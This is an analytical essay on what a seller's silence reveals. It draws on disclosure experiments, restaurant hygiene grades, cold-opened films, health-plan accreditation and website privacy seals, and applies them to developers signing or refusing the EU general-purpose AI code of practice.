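| Sessions | Average guess after silence | True average of unreported numbers | Share of the justified correction |
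|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | 60% |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | 60% |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 | 84% |
| New York University, no feedback | 2.08 | 1.63 | 67% |
| Ten numbers, no feedback | 3.42 | 2.62 | 72% |

Receivers without feedback treated silence as bad news, but they still guessed too high. The theoretical guess of 1 would have been too low, because senders also hid many 2s and 3s. In the first two groups, always guessing 1 would have put a receiver about 0.7 or 0.8 below the true average of the hidden numbers, while receivers' actual guesses were about 0.5 above it.

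### Why receivers were too trusting

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had been doing. Senders in the fixed-role sessions believed that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, close to the true average of 2.24. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to do slightly better by hiding it. In over 85% of their decisions, senders reported numbers above the guess they said they expected and hid numbers below it.

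Receivers' beliefs were less accurate. In the same sessions, they estimated that senders had reported 27% of 2s, when the true rate was 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. A receiver who thinks many 2s and 3s go unreported will guess too high when no message arrives. Participants were not paid for these estimates and may have made them carelessly, but the estimates fit the guesses that participants made for money.

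In the sessions where participants switched roles, the same people predicted receivers well but interpreted senders poorly, probably because the receiver's task is harder. A sender only has to predict a guess, while a receiver has to imagine what a sender would have done with each of five numbers and then work backward.

Some receivers guessed wrong even when the number was on their screen, perhaps from confusion or from sympathy for a sender with a low number. Jin and colleagues used those mistakes to estimate how common confusion and sympathy were, and found that the two together could not explain the high guesses after silence. Adding naivety to their statistical model brought its predictions much closer to the data. The researchers also estimated each person's naivety and found that most people were either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all. This is closer to the mixed audience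 in the previous section's naivety formula than to an audience in which everyone is slightly too trusting.

Risk aversion could also raise guesses, but only slightly. Jin and colleagues calculated that, given how senders behaved in the fixed-role sessions, the best guess was 1.62 for a receiver indifferent to risk and 1.67 for a moderately risk-averse one.

Higher stakes did not make receivers more suspicious either. Participants from the fixed-role sessions made one extra decision at ten times the usual pay, against a computer that repeated choices from earlier rounds. Receivers fell 9.3% short of the best achievable expected payoff, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. Senders' shortfall fell from 5.5% to 3.4%. With only 57 receivers making one guess each, the task could have missed a small improvement. Receivers also had no new information and nobody to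 consult, whereas a company making a large purchase could pay for more information and advice.

### Learning to distrust silence

Feedback after every round nearly eliminated the receivers' error. In the first 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Senders adapted too, and in the last five rounds they reported every 3 and two thirds of their 2s. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, receivers were off by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.59 in the last 15.

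Most of this learning seems to have come from finding out about specific mistakes. Receivers who found out that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.6. Receivers in the fixed-role sessions, who could not find this out, lowered theirs by about 0.2. Some of that smaller drop would be expected by chance after an unusually high guess.

Buyers in most markets can't all learn the true quality of every product after each purchase. Publishing statistics about which sellers disclose would be easier. Jin and colleagues tried this with the two groups that changed roles. After 45 rounds, participants saw how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, and then played five more rounds. Guesses after silence rose from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group that had received no feedback, and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group that had received it. Neither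 change was statistically significant.

The researchers' account of this remedy changed between versions of the study. In a VoxEU column on the 2015 version, they wrote that such statistics improved guesses and raised disclosure. In the introduction to the 2018 revision, they say only that learning from aggregate feedback is much slower, and the revision's five-round comparison shows no learning. Five rounds may be too few to detect slow learning, but the later results give a regulator little reason to rely on published disclosure rates. An AI regulator would also have to know how safe the silent developers were before it could compile such statistics.

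### Other laboratory games

Some earlier experiments came much closer to full unraveling. *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, 1989) describes laboratory markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and could reveal it or leave buyers to bid blind. Buyers did not at first assume the worst about items whose quality was hidden, but they moved toward that assumption step by step, and by the end the theory predicted behavior well.

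In these auctions, several buyers competed for each item, whereas each receiver in the Harvard game guessed alone. Jin and colleagues argue that auctions leave room for other biases to affect disclosure, which makes it harder to say what buyers inferred from silence. But many real audiences compete and can learn from prices, so the auctions are a reason not to treat the error in the Harvard game as typical of every market.

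Later two-player games have mostly reproduced the error. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated the fixed-role game without feedback on 60 students at the University of Maryland, allowing only whole-number guesses. Senders reported 29% of 2s and 6% of 1s, so they hid even more than at Harvard. Their reporting rates imply that the average unreported number was about 1.8, yet receivers guessed close to 3, as if they inferred almost nothing from silence. It is unclear why these receivers were so much more trusting than those at Harvard, but the difference between the two groups suggests that the 60% in the table should not be taken as a fixed feature of human psychology.

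Another 60 students played a version with two secret numbers, in which a sender could report both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected receivers who saw only one number to become more suspicious of the other. Senders expected this too, and they reported 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5%. But receivers were no more suspicious than before. A developer that publishes its results on cyberattacks might likewise publish its results on biological weapons when it doesn't need to, because it fears that leaving them out would make readers suspicious, when few would be.

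Unraveling can stop early even when no receiver is naive. Farina and Leccese cite a 2015 experiment in which a computer played the receiver, so no receiver could be naive, and senders still withheld information. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, who ran that experiment, have since argued that limited depth of reasoning can explain such results. A sender with a 2 has reason to disclose only after working out that senders with 3s, 4s and 5s will disclose, and some people don't reason that far.

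What receivers infer from silence also depends on what they would like to be true. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden information reflected on the receivers themselves. Compared with when the information was neutral, receivers were less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion was unflattering to them, but no more skeptical when it was flattering. A company that has built its main product on an uncertified model may have a similar reason not to dwell on the missing certificate.

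### Would the audiences for AI do better?

Buyers of AI are much like the receivers who got no feedback. Jin and colleagues expect unraveling for qualities that buyers can judge soon after a purchase, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and doubt it for qualities such as the fat content of a salad dressing. A hidden risk of serious misuse is even harder to observe. Suppose a high-risk model has a 1% chance of causing a visible disaster each year, and a low-risk model has a 0.1% chance. A customer who at first thinks a model is 20% likely to be high-risk should still think it about 19% likely after five years without a disaster. Many customers would probably find those five years much more reassuring than that.

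Regulators and large customers, however, employ specialists and deal repeatedly with the same few developers, whereas the experiment matched students anonymously to exclude the effects of reputation. A regulator can also ask a developer why it has no certificate, while receivers in the experiment could not ask senders why they had stayed silent. Some participants showed hardly any naivety, so an organization that chooses its analysts well might avoid the mistake from the start.

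I have found no disclosure game that tests this with professional buyers or regulators.

 

Neither the Harvard nor the Maryland experiment recruited experts, so the case for expert audiences rests on reasoning rather than data. There is even less evidence on AI systems as receivers. The 2025 paper *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* describes language models playing a game in which a group must identify an outsider without revealing a shared secret. The models could spot the outsider but gave away too much and lost. Players in that game have no verifiable reports to withhold, so it does not show whether a purchasing assistant built on a language model would treat a missing certificate as a bad sign.

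Even an expert may not learn to interpret silence from repeated dealings alone. Receivers in the fixed-role sessions faced silence about 15 times each without learning to interpret it, while those who got feedback faced it only seven or eight times each and largely corrected their error. A regulator that meets a handful of developers several times a year could get that much experience fairly soon, but it would need to find out after each refusal how safe the model had been, for instance by testing the model itself.

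## Restaurants, films, health plans and website seals

In real markets, sellers have money at stake, and several obstacles to disclosure act at once. Field studies therefore rarely isolate one mistake as neatly as the Harvard game did, but they show how much can be inferred from a seller's silence in practice.

### Restaurants that could decline a grade

Restaurant grading in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, came close to meeting the theory's conditions. County inspectors visit every restaurant twice a year without warning. From October 2011, they began each visit by asking the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade from A to D. If the manager agreed, the county posted the grade on its website and gave the restaurant a card it could choose to display. If the manager declined, the website listed the restaurant as "not participating". The county still published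 every violation and the rules for turning violations into a grade, so a customer could work out the missing grade with some effort.

Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the results of 65,129 routine inspections of 19,719 restaurants under this system. Managers accepted a grade in only 58% of the inspections. The rate was 66% when the inspection merited an A, 49% for a B, and 30% for a C or D.

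Refusing a grade was therefore a bad sign, but a weak one. Managers refused in 70% of inspections where the restaurant deserved a C or D and in 40% of all the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. For a customer worried only about Cs and Ds, a refusal should have raised the estimated chance of one from 9% to 14%. Almost half the refusals came from restaurants that deserved an A.

The researchers then split each grade into a better and a worse half, using the latest inspection of each restaurant.

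| Latest inspection | Share of managers that accepted a grade |
|---|---|
| A, no violations | 60% |
| A, one to three minor violations | 67% |
| B, better half | 47% |
| B, worse half | 42% |
| C or D, better half | 30% |
| C or D, worse half | 23% |

Restaurants with worse hygiene accepted grades less often, except that spotless restaurants accepted less often than nearly spotless ones. Bederson and colleagues attribute this exception to countersignaling, which requires independent evidence of quality. Here that evidence came from Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants. After adjusting for past inspections and other differences, the researchers found that spotless and nearly spotless restaurants accepted grades equally often if they were not on Yelp. Among restaurants on Yelp, the spotless ones accepted about 12 percentage points less often, and among those with more than 60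 reviews, the gap was 30 points. B restaurants showed no such pattern.

This is good evidence that outside reputation affects who stays silent, but it doesn't prove that managers were deliberately sending a message. Yelp reviewers write mostly about food and service. Managers also had to decide before the inspection, when few could have known whether the inspector would find one minor fault or none. When the researchers sort restaurants by their previous inspection, whose result the managers knew, there is still a gap, though it is smaller, at 2 points. But the study has no data on whether diners understood the message, and a diner who treated every refusal as bad news would have misjudged some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

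The data give less support to the idea that good restaurants refused grades because they feared a worse result later. If they had, restaurants with more erratic records should have refused more often, but they were no more likely to refuse. Managers whose last posted grade was an A were 41 percentage points more likely than others to accept another. Habit may explain much of that difference, since managers who had accepted a grade accepted again 81% of the time, and those who had refused one refused again 71% of the time.

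None of this fully explains why so many restaurants with an A or a B refused a free grade. Bederson and colleagues suggest that small inconveniences mattered, because refusal was the default and the manager might be out when the inspector arrived. Public attention mattered too. Local newspapers covered the scheme only when it began, and restaurants inspected in its first three months were still more likely to accept a grade at their latest inspection (58%, against 52% for the rest).

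Most diners probably never saw the words "not participating". A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighborhood and found that 21 had agreed to have a grade posted online, but only seven displayed the card, all with an A. At the other 19, a customer at the door could not tell whether the restaurant had refused a grade or had a C on the county's website.

### Compulsory grades in Los Angeles

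Los Angeles County made disclosure mandatory, voting to require restaurants to display a grade card in the window a month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens in November 1997. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score before the cards, but afterward an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the program began to 83% by 2003.

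Scores could have risen because restaurants cleaned their kitchens or because inspectors became more lenient. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which led Jin and Leslie to conclude that kitchens were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the 20% drop in the debates.

A later reanalysis did not support the health effect. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling by 1998. The researchers also applied the original analysis to other Southern California counties, which had not changed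 their grading, and found an equally large "effect".

The original statistical model also used the same trend for foodborne illness and other digestive disorders outside Los Angeles, although foodborne illness was falling there and other digestive disorders were rising. When Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated fall in admissions under compulsory display went from roughly a quarter to zero. In a comparison with the whole state, a smaller effect remained for the original list of diseases, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning.

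Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding matters most for the unraveling argument because it shows that customers used the information once it was posted in the window. But without the hospital data, nobody can be sure how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

It is also unclear how much of the change depended on making display mandatory. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to adopt the rule, and many took several months to do so. Until then, their restaurants received the same official card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between these restaurants and those that had to display their cards. Perhaps most restaurants displayed their cards voluntarily, as the theory predicts. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may also have been preparing for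 display to become mandatory.

Still, compulsory display is a sensible remedy when customers don't notice that a grade is missing. It puts the grade where people decide whether to eat. Customers also no longer have to guess why a restaurant shows no grade, because it either is breaking the rule or hasn't been inspected yet. A subsidy would have done little in Maricopa, where the grade was already free.

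A milder rule would let sellers refuse certification but require them to display the refusal. Maricopa County displayed refusals only on a website, so its many refusals are poor evidence of what a "not participating" sign on the door would do. The AI equivalent of the door sign would be a notice on the page where customers buy access to an uncertified model. A regulator would have to decide which companies must display the notice, and customers would have to know what the missing certificate covers.

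### Films withheld from critics

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens. In a "cold opening" they don't, and the first reviews appear only after people have started buying tickets. A studio has seen its own film and can arrange a screening cheaply, so moviegoers should assume that a film without reviews is bad.

The films that studios withhold from critics before release are worse on average. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 films with wide releases in the United States. They compared withheld films with others of similar quality, as judged by critics' eventual reviews, and estimated that a cold opening raised American box-office revenue by 10% to 30%. Audiences were also more disappointed by these films. Jin and colleagues cite the study as field evidence for the error they found in the laboratory, since moviegoers did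 not fully infer that unreviewed films tend to be worse.

This gain has to come from people who would have been put off by a bad review but weren't put off by a missing one. People who never look at reviews can't account for it directly, because they would buy the same tickets either way. Moviegoers may hear about a bad review from newspapers, websites or friends, but they notice a missing review only if they look for it. Those who account for the gain resemble the naive customers in the earlier calculations.

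One weakness of the estimate is that studios choose which films to withhold from critics. They might choose horror sequels and broad comedies whose fans care little about reviews, and such films might earn more than others of the same quality even when reviewed. However, an earlier version of the study found no similar gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where reviews were generally available by the time of release. We would expect this pattern if the missing reviews caused the gain.

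Studios withhold bad films from critics only occasionally, which is odd if doing so pays this well. They may want to keep the goodwill of critics, directors and stars. Or they may overestimate how suspicious the public is and so disclose more than they need to, like the players in Maryland who expected receivers to be more skeptical than they were.

### Health plans and their competitors

Health maintenance organizations, or HMOs, are American health insurers that mainly cover treatment by a chosen network of doctors and hospitals. Since 1991, they have been able to seek accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a private non-profit. The committee also collects standard measures of the care members receive, which an HMO could publish or keep private.

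Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, studied which health plans used this opportunity and found that disclosure was far from complete. Plans disclosed to set themselves apart from their rivals, and they had less incentive to do so in highly competitive markets.

The unraveling argument does not predict this, since it does not depend on how many rivals a seller has. Jin's finding fits better with the models in which sellers withhold information about quality because revealing it would intensify price competition. Accreditation may also do less to distinguish a plan when another plan in town already has it. In Maricopa, restaurants with more competitors in the same ZIP code were also less likely to accept a grade, although Bederson and colleagues treat this as a correlation, not an effect of competition.

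The unraveling argument assumes that a seller's reward depends only on how good the audience thinks it is. That assumption failed for health plans, because a plan's profit also depends on what customers think of competing plans and how those plans respond. An observer who knows only that a plan lacks accreditation can't tell whether it would have failed the review or saw little to gain from passing.

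Many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at American hospitals that lack credentials from the industry's main accrediting body, as Dranove and Jin point out. These insurers don't have to work out why a hospital has no credentials, because they refuse to pay whatever the explanation. This gives good hospitals a strong reason to apply, which makes going without credentials much better evidence of a problem.

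### Website seals that attracted worse sites

In the markets above, nondisclosure was generally either a bad sign or hard to interpret, but for one privacy seal, having the certificate was a worse sign than not having it.

In the early years of online shopping, websites could pay an organization called TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and then display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software automatically entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the site offered to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

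Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Complex sites can fail automatic tests in more ways than simple ones, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

This result had two causes. The first was weak checking, since TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own descriptions of their practices and on user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its members included a company whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent, and a site offering "free" gifts that brought one tester 485 emails a week.

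The second was that dubious sites had more to gain. In a blog post about the study, Edelman (2006) explained that once users have seen a seal on dozens of legitimate sites, a dubious site can display the same seal to persuade more people to buy or register. Suppose a seal costs 4. A famous shop gains 3 because customers already trust it, an honest newcomer gains 6, and a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains 10. If the certifier approves every applicant, the newcomer and the address seller apply and the famous shop does not. If the certifier catches 70% of address sellers and keeps their fees, an address seller can expect to gain only 3, which is less than the fee, so it stays away too.

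Some famous companies did display the seal, including eBay and Microsoft, which made it more valuable to other sites. Edelman used old membership lists to trace how the mix of members changed. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% of those in January 2006 did. He had no tests from the earlier years, so the comparison assumes that sites did not change their behavior. The increase fits his theory that users learn slowly, so a seal can benefit for years from the reputation of its first holders.

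The certifier had little reason to stop this, because it earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it approved and nothing from those it rejected.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting his data, because TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were judging different things. TRUSTe's rules dealt with privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads contained. Edelman argued that his measure was fairer because users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Customers could make the same mistake with an AI certificate that covers a developer's paperwork, by taking it as a statement about what the developer's models can do.

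Edelman also examined a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, an American network of business self-regulation groups. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation. Only three of the 287 sites with the seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about seven expected at the average failure rate.

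| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the seal | 924 | 287 |
| Failure rate with the seal | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate without the seal | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of untrustworthy sites without the seal | 99.62% | 99.98% |
| Share of trustworthy sites without the seal | 99.83% | 99.94% |
| Likelihood ratio for going without | 0.998 | 1.0003 |

The contrast suggests that a stricter check keeps bad sites out, but three failures are too few to prove it. The difference between BBBOnLine's members and other sites was not statistically significant. In Edelman's analysis of complex sites, the printed estimate is unfavorable to BBBOnLine, although his text says the favorable result holds there too.

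The last row of the table, calculated from Edelman's counts, shows that the absence of either seal revealed little about a site's risk. Lacking the TRUSTe seal was technically a sign of lower risk, but so few sites had the seal that learning a site lacked it barely changed the odds. Most of the half-million sites had probably never considered applying. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and all of them know about the available schemes. If a lenient certificate attracted mainly risky developers, going without it could be a much clearer sign of safety than it was for websites.

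### Visibility, repeat purchase and strictness

Customers responded most clearly when they could see the information as they were deciding. Los Angeles restaurants displayed their hygiene cards in the window, and their revenue began to track their hygiene. A website without a seal or a film without reviews looks like any other unless customers notice what is missing. Maricopa County labeled restaurants that didn't participate, but diners had to visit the county's website to see the label.

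Repeat purchases help only if buyers learn what the seller was hiding. Moviegoers know within two hours whether a film is bad and can warn their friends, so a studio profits from silence only briefly. A diner may return to a restaurant every week without seeing the kitchen, and someone who falls ill may not know which meal caused it. Similarly, people who receive junk email may not know which site is responsible, since they have usually given one address to many sites. SiteAdvisor could trace the senders only because it used a new address for each form.

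A brand can partly make up for this by pooling the experience of many customers. An article in the magazine Choices about Jin and Leslie's research reports that, before the grade cards, chain restaurants in Los Angeles had better hygiene on average than independent ones, because chains had a reputation to protect. Franchised branches tended to be less clean than branches the chain owned. Frontier developers also have brands to protect, but this gives them a reason to prevent only the failures that customers can trace back to them.

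How strict the check is affects whether a missing certificate is a bad sign. Maricopa inspectors looked at the kitchen, so a dirty restaurant could not get an A just by asking for one. TRUSTe mostly took sites at their word, which suited sites willing to mislead. But strict checks can also reduce the number of applicants. BBBOnLine's evaluations created a backlog. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates by the time of Edelman's study, and it later closed the program to new applicants. Nearly every honest website lacked its seal, so lacking one was not evidence that a site was dishonest. For refusal to be strong evidence of risk, a scheme needs a check that risky companies fail and a process that most safe companies will go through. Maricopa's grades were free and came from real inspections, and even there a refusal less than doubled the odds that a restaurant deserved a C or D.

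## The EU code of practice and the developers that did not sign

Most of the leading American and European AI developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta has publicly refused. The code is a pledge rather than a certificate, since no outside body inspects developers before they sign. But signing is voluntary and the European Commission publishes the signatories' names, so a missing signature, like a missing certificate, raises the question of whether the developer's AI is high risk.

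### What a signature commits a developer to

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Such a model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not a company signs the code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 as one way for a company to show that it complies.

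*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out how to comply with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which carry "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *AI Act*, a guide to the code by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, lists the chapter's main measures as keeping a safety framework up to date, identifying a model's systemic risks and working out how they might arise.

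A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected smaller fines.

To sign, a senior executive fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final code. A careless developer could therefore have signed in 2025 almost as easily as a careful one. In Spence's terms, signing does little to separate the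 two, so a signature alone is weak evidence of safety.

A refusal could still be strong evidence of risk, because few large developers refuse. How strong it is depends on what kind of developer turns down a pledge that is easy to make.

### Who signed

The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| Chapters signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
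| Safety and Security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

All the large developers in the top row were on the European Commission's list of signatories in both April and September 2026, although the total changed. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the April list had 28, not counting xAI. By September, eight little-known organizations were no longer on the list and one had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures.

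Developers can sign part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. An observer who counted xAI as a non-signatory and inferred that it was avoiding scrutiny of its safety practices would be wrong.

The absence of Chinese developers is harder to interpret. The Commission invited companies that operate in the EU or plan to, and a developer with little business there gains little from easier compliance with EU law. Its absence would then be little evidence of its risk either way, as with the many websites that lacked a privacy seal and had probably never considered buying one. This explanation doesn't fit Meta, which has a large European business and announced that it had considered the code and rejected it.

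### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that the code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Geek News Central, 2025). He also wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

The Commission rejects the claim about scope, stating in its questions and answers that the code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. But its spokesman Thomas Regnier later gave Meta's argument some support. In April 2026, reporters asked about Anthropic's cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* quotes Regnier as replying that Anthropic had committed to the code, and that this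 framework included an obligation to assess and mitigate risks even from a service that might not be offered in Europe. Lawyers dispute whether the Act itself applies to a model before its release, so a company could reasonably worry that signing would commit it to duties it might otherwise contest in court.

Cost could also explain the refusal. Every developer has to comply with the Act, so signing adds costs only if complying through the code is more expensive than complying some other way. The Commission says the code is the cheaper route, and if so, a company that intends to obey the law has no financial reason to refuse. Meta says the code requires more than the law does, which would make signing more expensive.

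That extra cost may depend on how a developer releases its models. A company that lets anyone download its models, as Meta has done with Llama, cannot monitor their use as easily as one that runs them on its own servers, so commitments to monitor models after release would be a heavier burden for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also offers models for download, yet it signed all three chapters.

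High risk would also predict refusal. To sign, a developer whose safety work falls well short of the code would have to either spend more to catch up or hope that nobody checks. If it refused, it would have good reason to describe its objection as a legal one.

### How far the refusal can separate these explanations

Some invented numbers show how much the legal explanation matters. Suppose that 20% of developers are high-risk, and that 30% of both high-risk and low-risk developers have a legal objection strong enough to make them refuse. Of the rest, half of the high-risk developers and 5% of the low-risk ones refuse for other reasons. In total, 65% of high-risk developers and 33.5% of low-risk ones refuse.

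| What the observer knows about a refusing developer | Probability that it is high-risk |
|---|---|
| It refused because of a legal objection | 20% |
| It refused, for unknown reasons | 33% |
| It refused and had no legal objection | 71% |

The observer may learn nothing from a developer's stated reason for refusing, although the true reason would be very informative. If every developer that refuses cites the law, the estimate stays at 33%. The calculation also assumes that legal objections are equally common among safe and risky developers. They may be more common among risky ones, since a company is more likely to find a rule excessive if its own practice is far from what the rule requires. In that case the first row should be above 20%.

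Meta's response to another EU code is better evidence of why it didn't sign the general-purpose code than its own explanation. In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign the EU code on labeling AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of European public policy, presented this as part of a commitment dating from 2024. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the other signatories. Meta's decision makes a blanket political objection to voluntary EU codes less likely, but it leaves open whether Meta dislikes the legal drafting of the general-purpose code or the safety work it requires.

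If copyright had been Meta's only concern, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Its refusal of all three chapters suggests that it objected either to the whole code or to parts that included the safety chapter. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta was also the last major American developer outside the federal government's model reviews. The two refusals are not independent evidence, however, because a single policy of avoiding outside review, whatever its motive, could explain both.

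Meta had a senior executive announce its refusal, however, which suggests that it was not trying to hide poor safety work. A company with that aim would prefer that nobody noticed its missing signature, and the laboratory and film studies suggest that silence often goes unpunished. Meta may have judged that reporters would notice anyway, or it may have seen a political benefit in Washington, where, according to Bertuzzi, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Both safe and risky companies could gain from refusing in this way.

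Together, these facts justify a modest increase in an observer's estimate of Meta's risk. The number of signatories can't narrow that estimate further. The share of developers that abstain sets an upper limit on the probability that an abstainer is high-risk, but among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, only Meta declined the safety chapter. If even one of the eight is high-risk, it could be Meta, so the limit doesn't help here.

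### What the Commission told non-signatories to expect

According to the European Commission's Q&A on signing the code, a company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout each model's life.

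The Commission's page justifies the extra requests by saying that the AI Office will know less about how a non-signatory complies. This response is milder than Milgrom's extreme skepticism, because the Commission treats a refusal to sign as a gap in its knowledge that it can fill by asking, not as proof of bad practice.

A gap analysis could also help test Meta's explanation. A developer that objects only to the code's legal wording should be able to show, item by item, that its safety measures match those in the code, while one that objects to the work the code requires would have gaps to explain. The AI Office can make this comparison if it receives the analysis, but customers and investors can only if the developer publishes it.

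The promise of lighter treatment for signatories may be worth most to the companies with the most to hide. Suppose that complying with the code costs any developer 5, while answering the extra questions for non-signatories costs a safe developer 2 and a risky one 8. The safe developer refuses to sign and the risky one signs. Refusal would then be evidence of safety, much as the lack of a TRUSTe seal was very slight evidence that a website was trustworthy.

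The AI Office can prevent this by checking signatories closely. If these checks raised a risky developer's cost of keeping to the code from 5 to 12, the developer would no longer gain by signing. In November 2026, three non-profit groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations still rest on developers' own declarations. Their letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. That capacity is small for now; Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

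Signatories also differ in how much they let the Commission see, and a signature alone does not reveal this difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. In May 2026, KFGO reported, the Commission's spokesman said that OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a model, while talks with Anthropic were not yet at a stage where he could speculate about access. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

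### The first information requests

The AI Office could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August 2026. It had spent the previous year in what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still tries these first. If a dialogue is not sufficient, it may use formal powers, which include requesting information, testing a model, requiring a developer to reduce risks, and ordering a model off the market.

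The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while an article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests.

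Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The safety and security requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered protection against theft and attack, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The transparency and copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering inaccurately is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

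The copyright requests come closest to a regulator acting on silence. The AI Office demanded missing information from companies that had disclosed nothing and had not talked to it. Few of them can have been signatories. The September list had only 21 full signatories, so at least ten of the recipients must have been outside it, and probably many more, since the large signatories had been in talks with the AI Office for a year. But publishing a training-data summary is a legal duty, so these companies may have drawn attention by appearing to break the law, and a missing signature alone would not have put them in this group.

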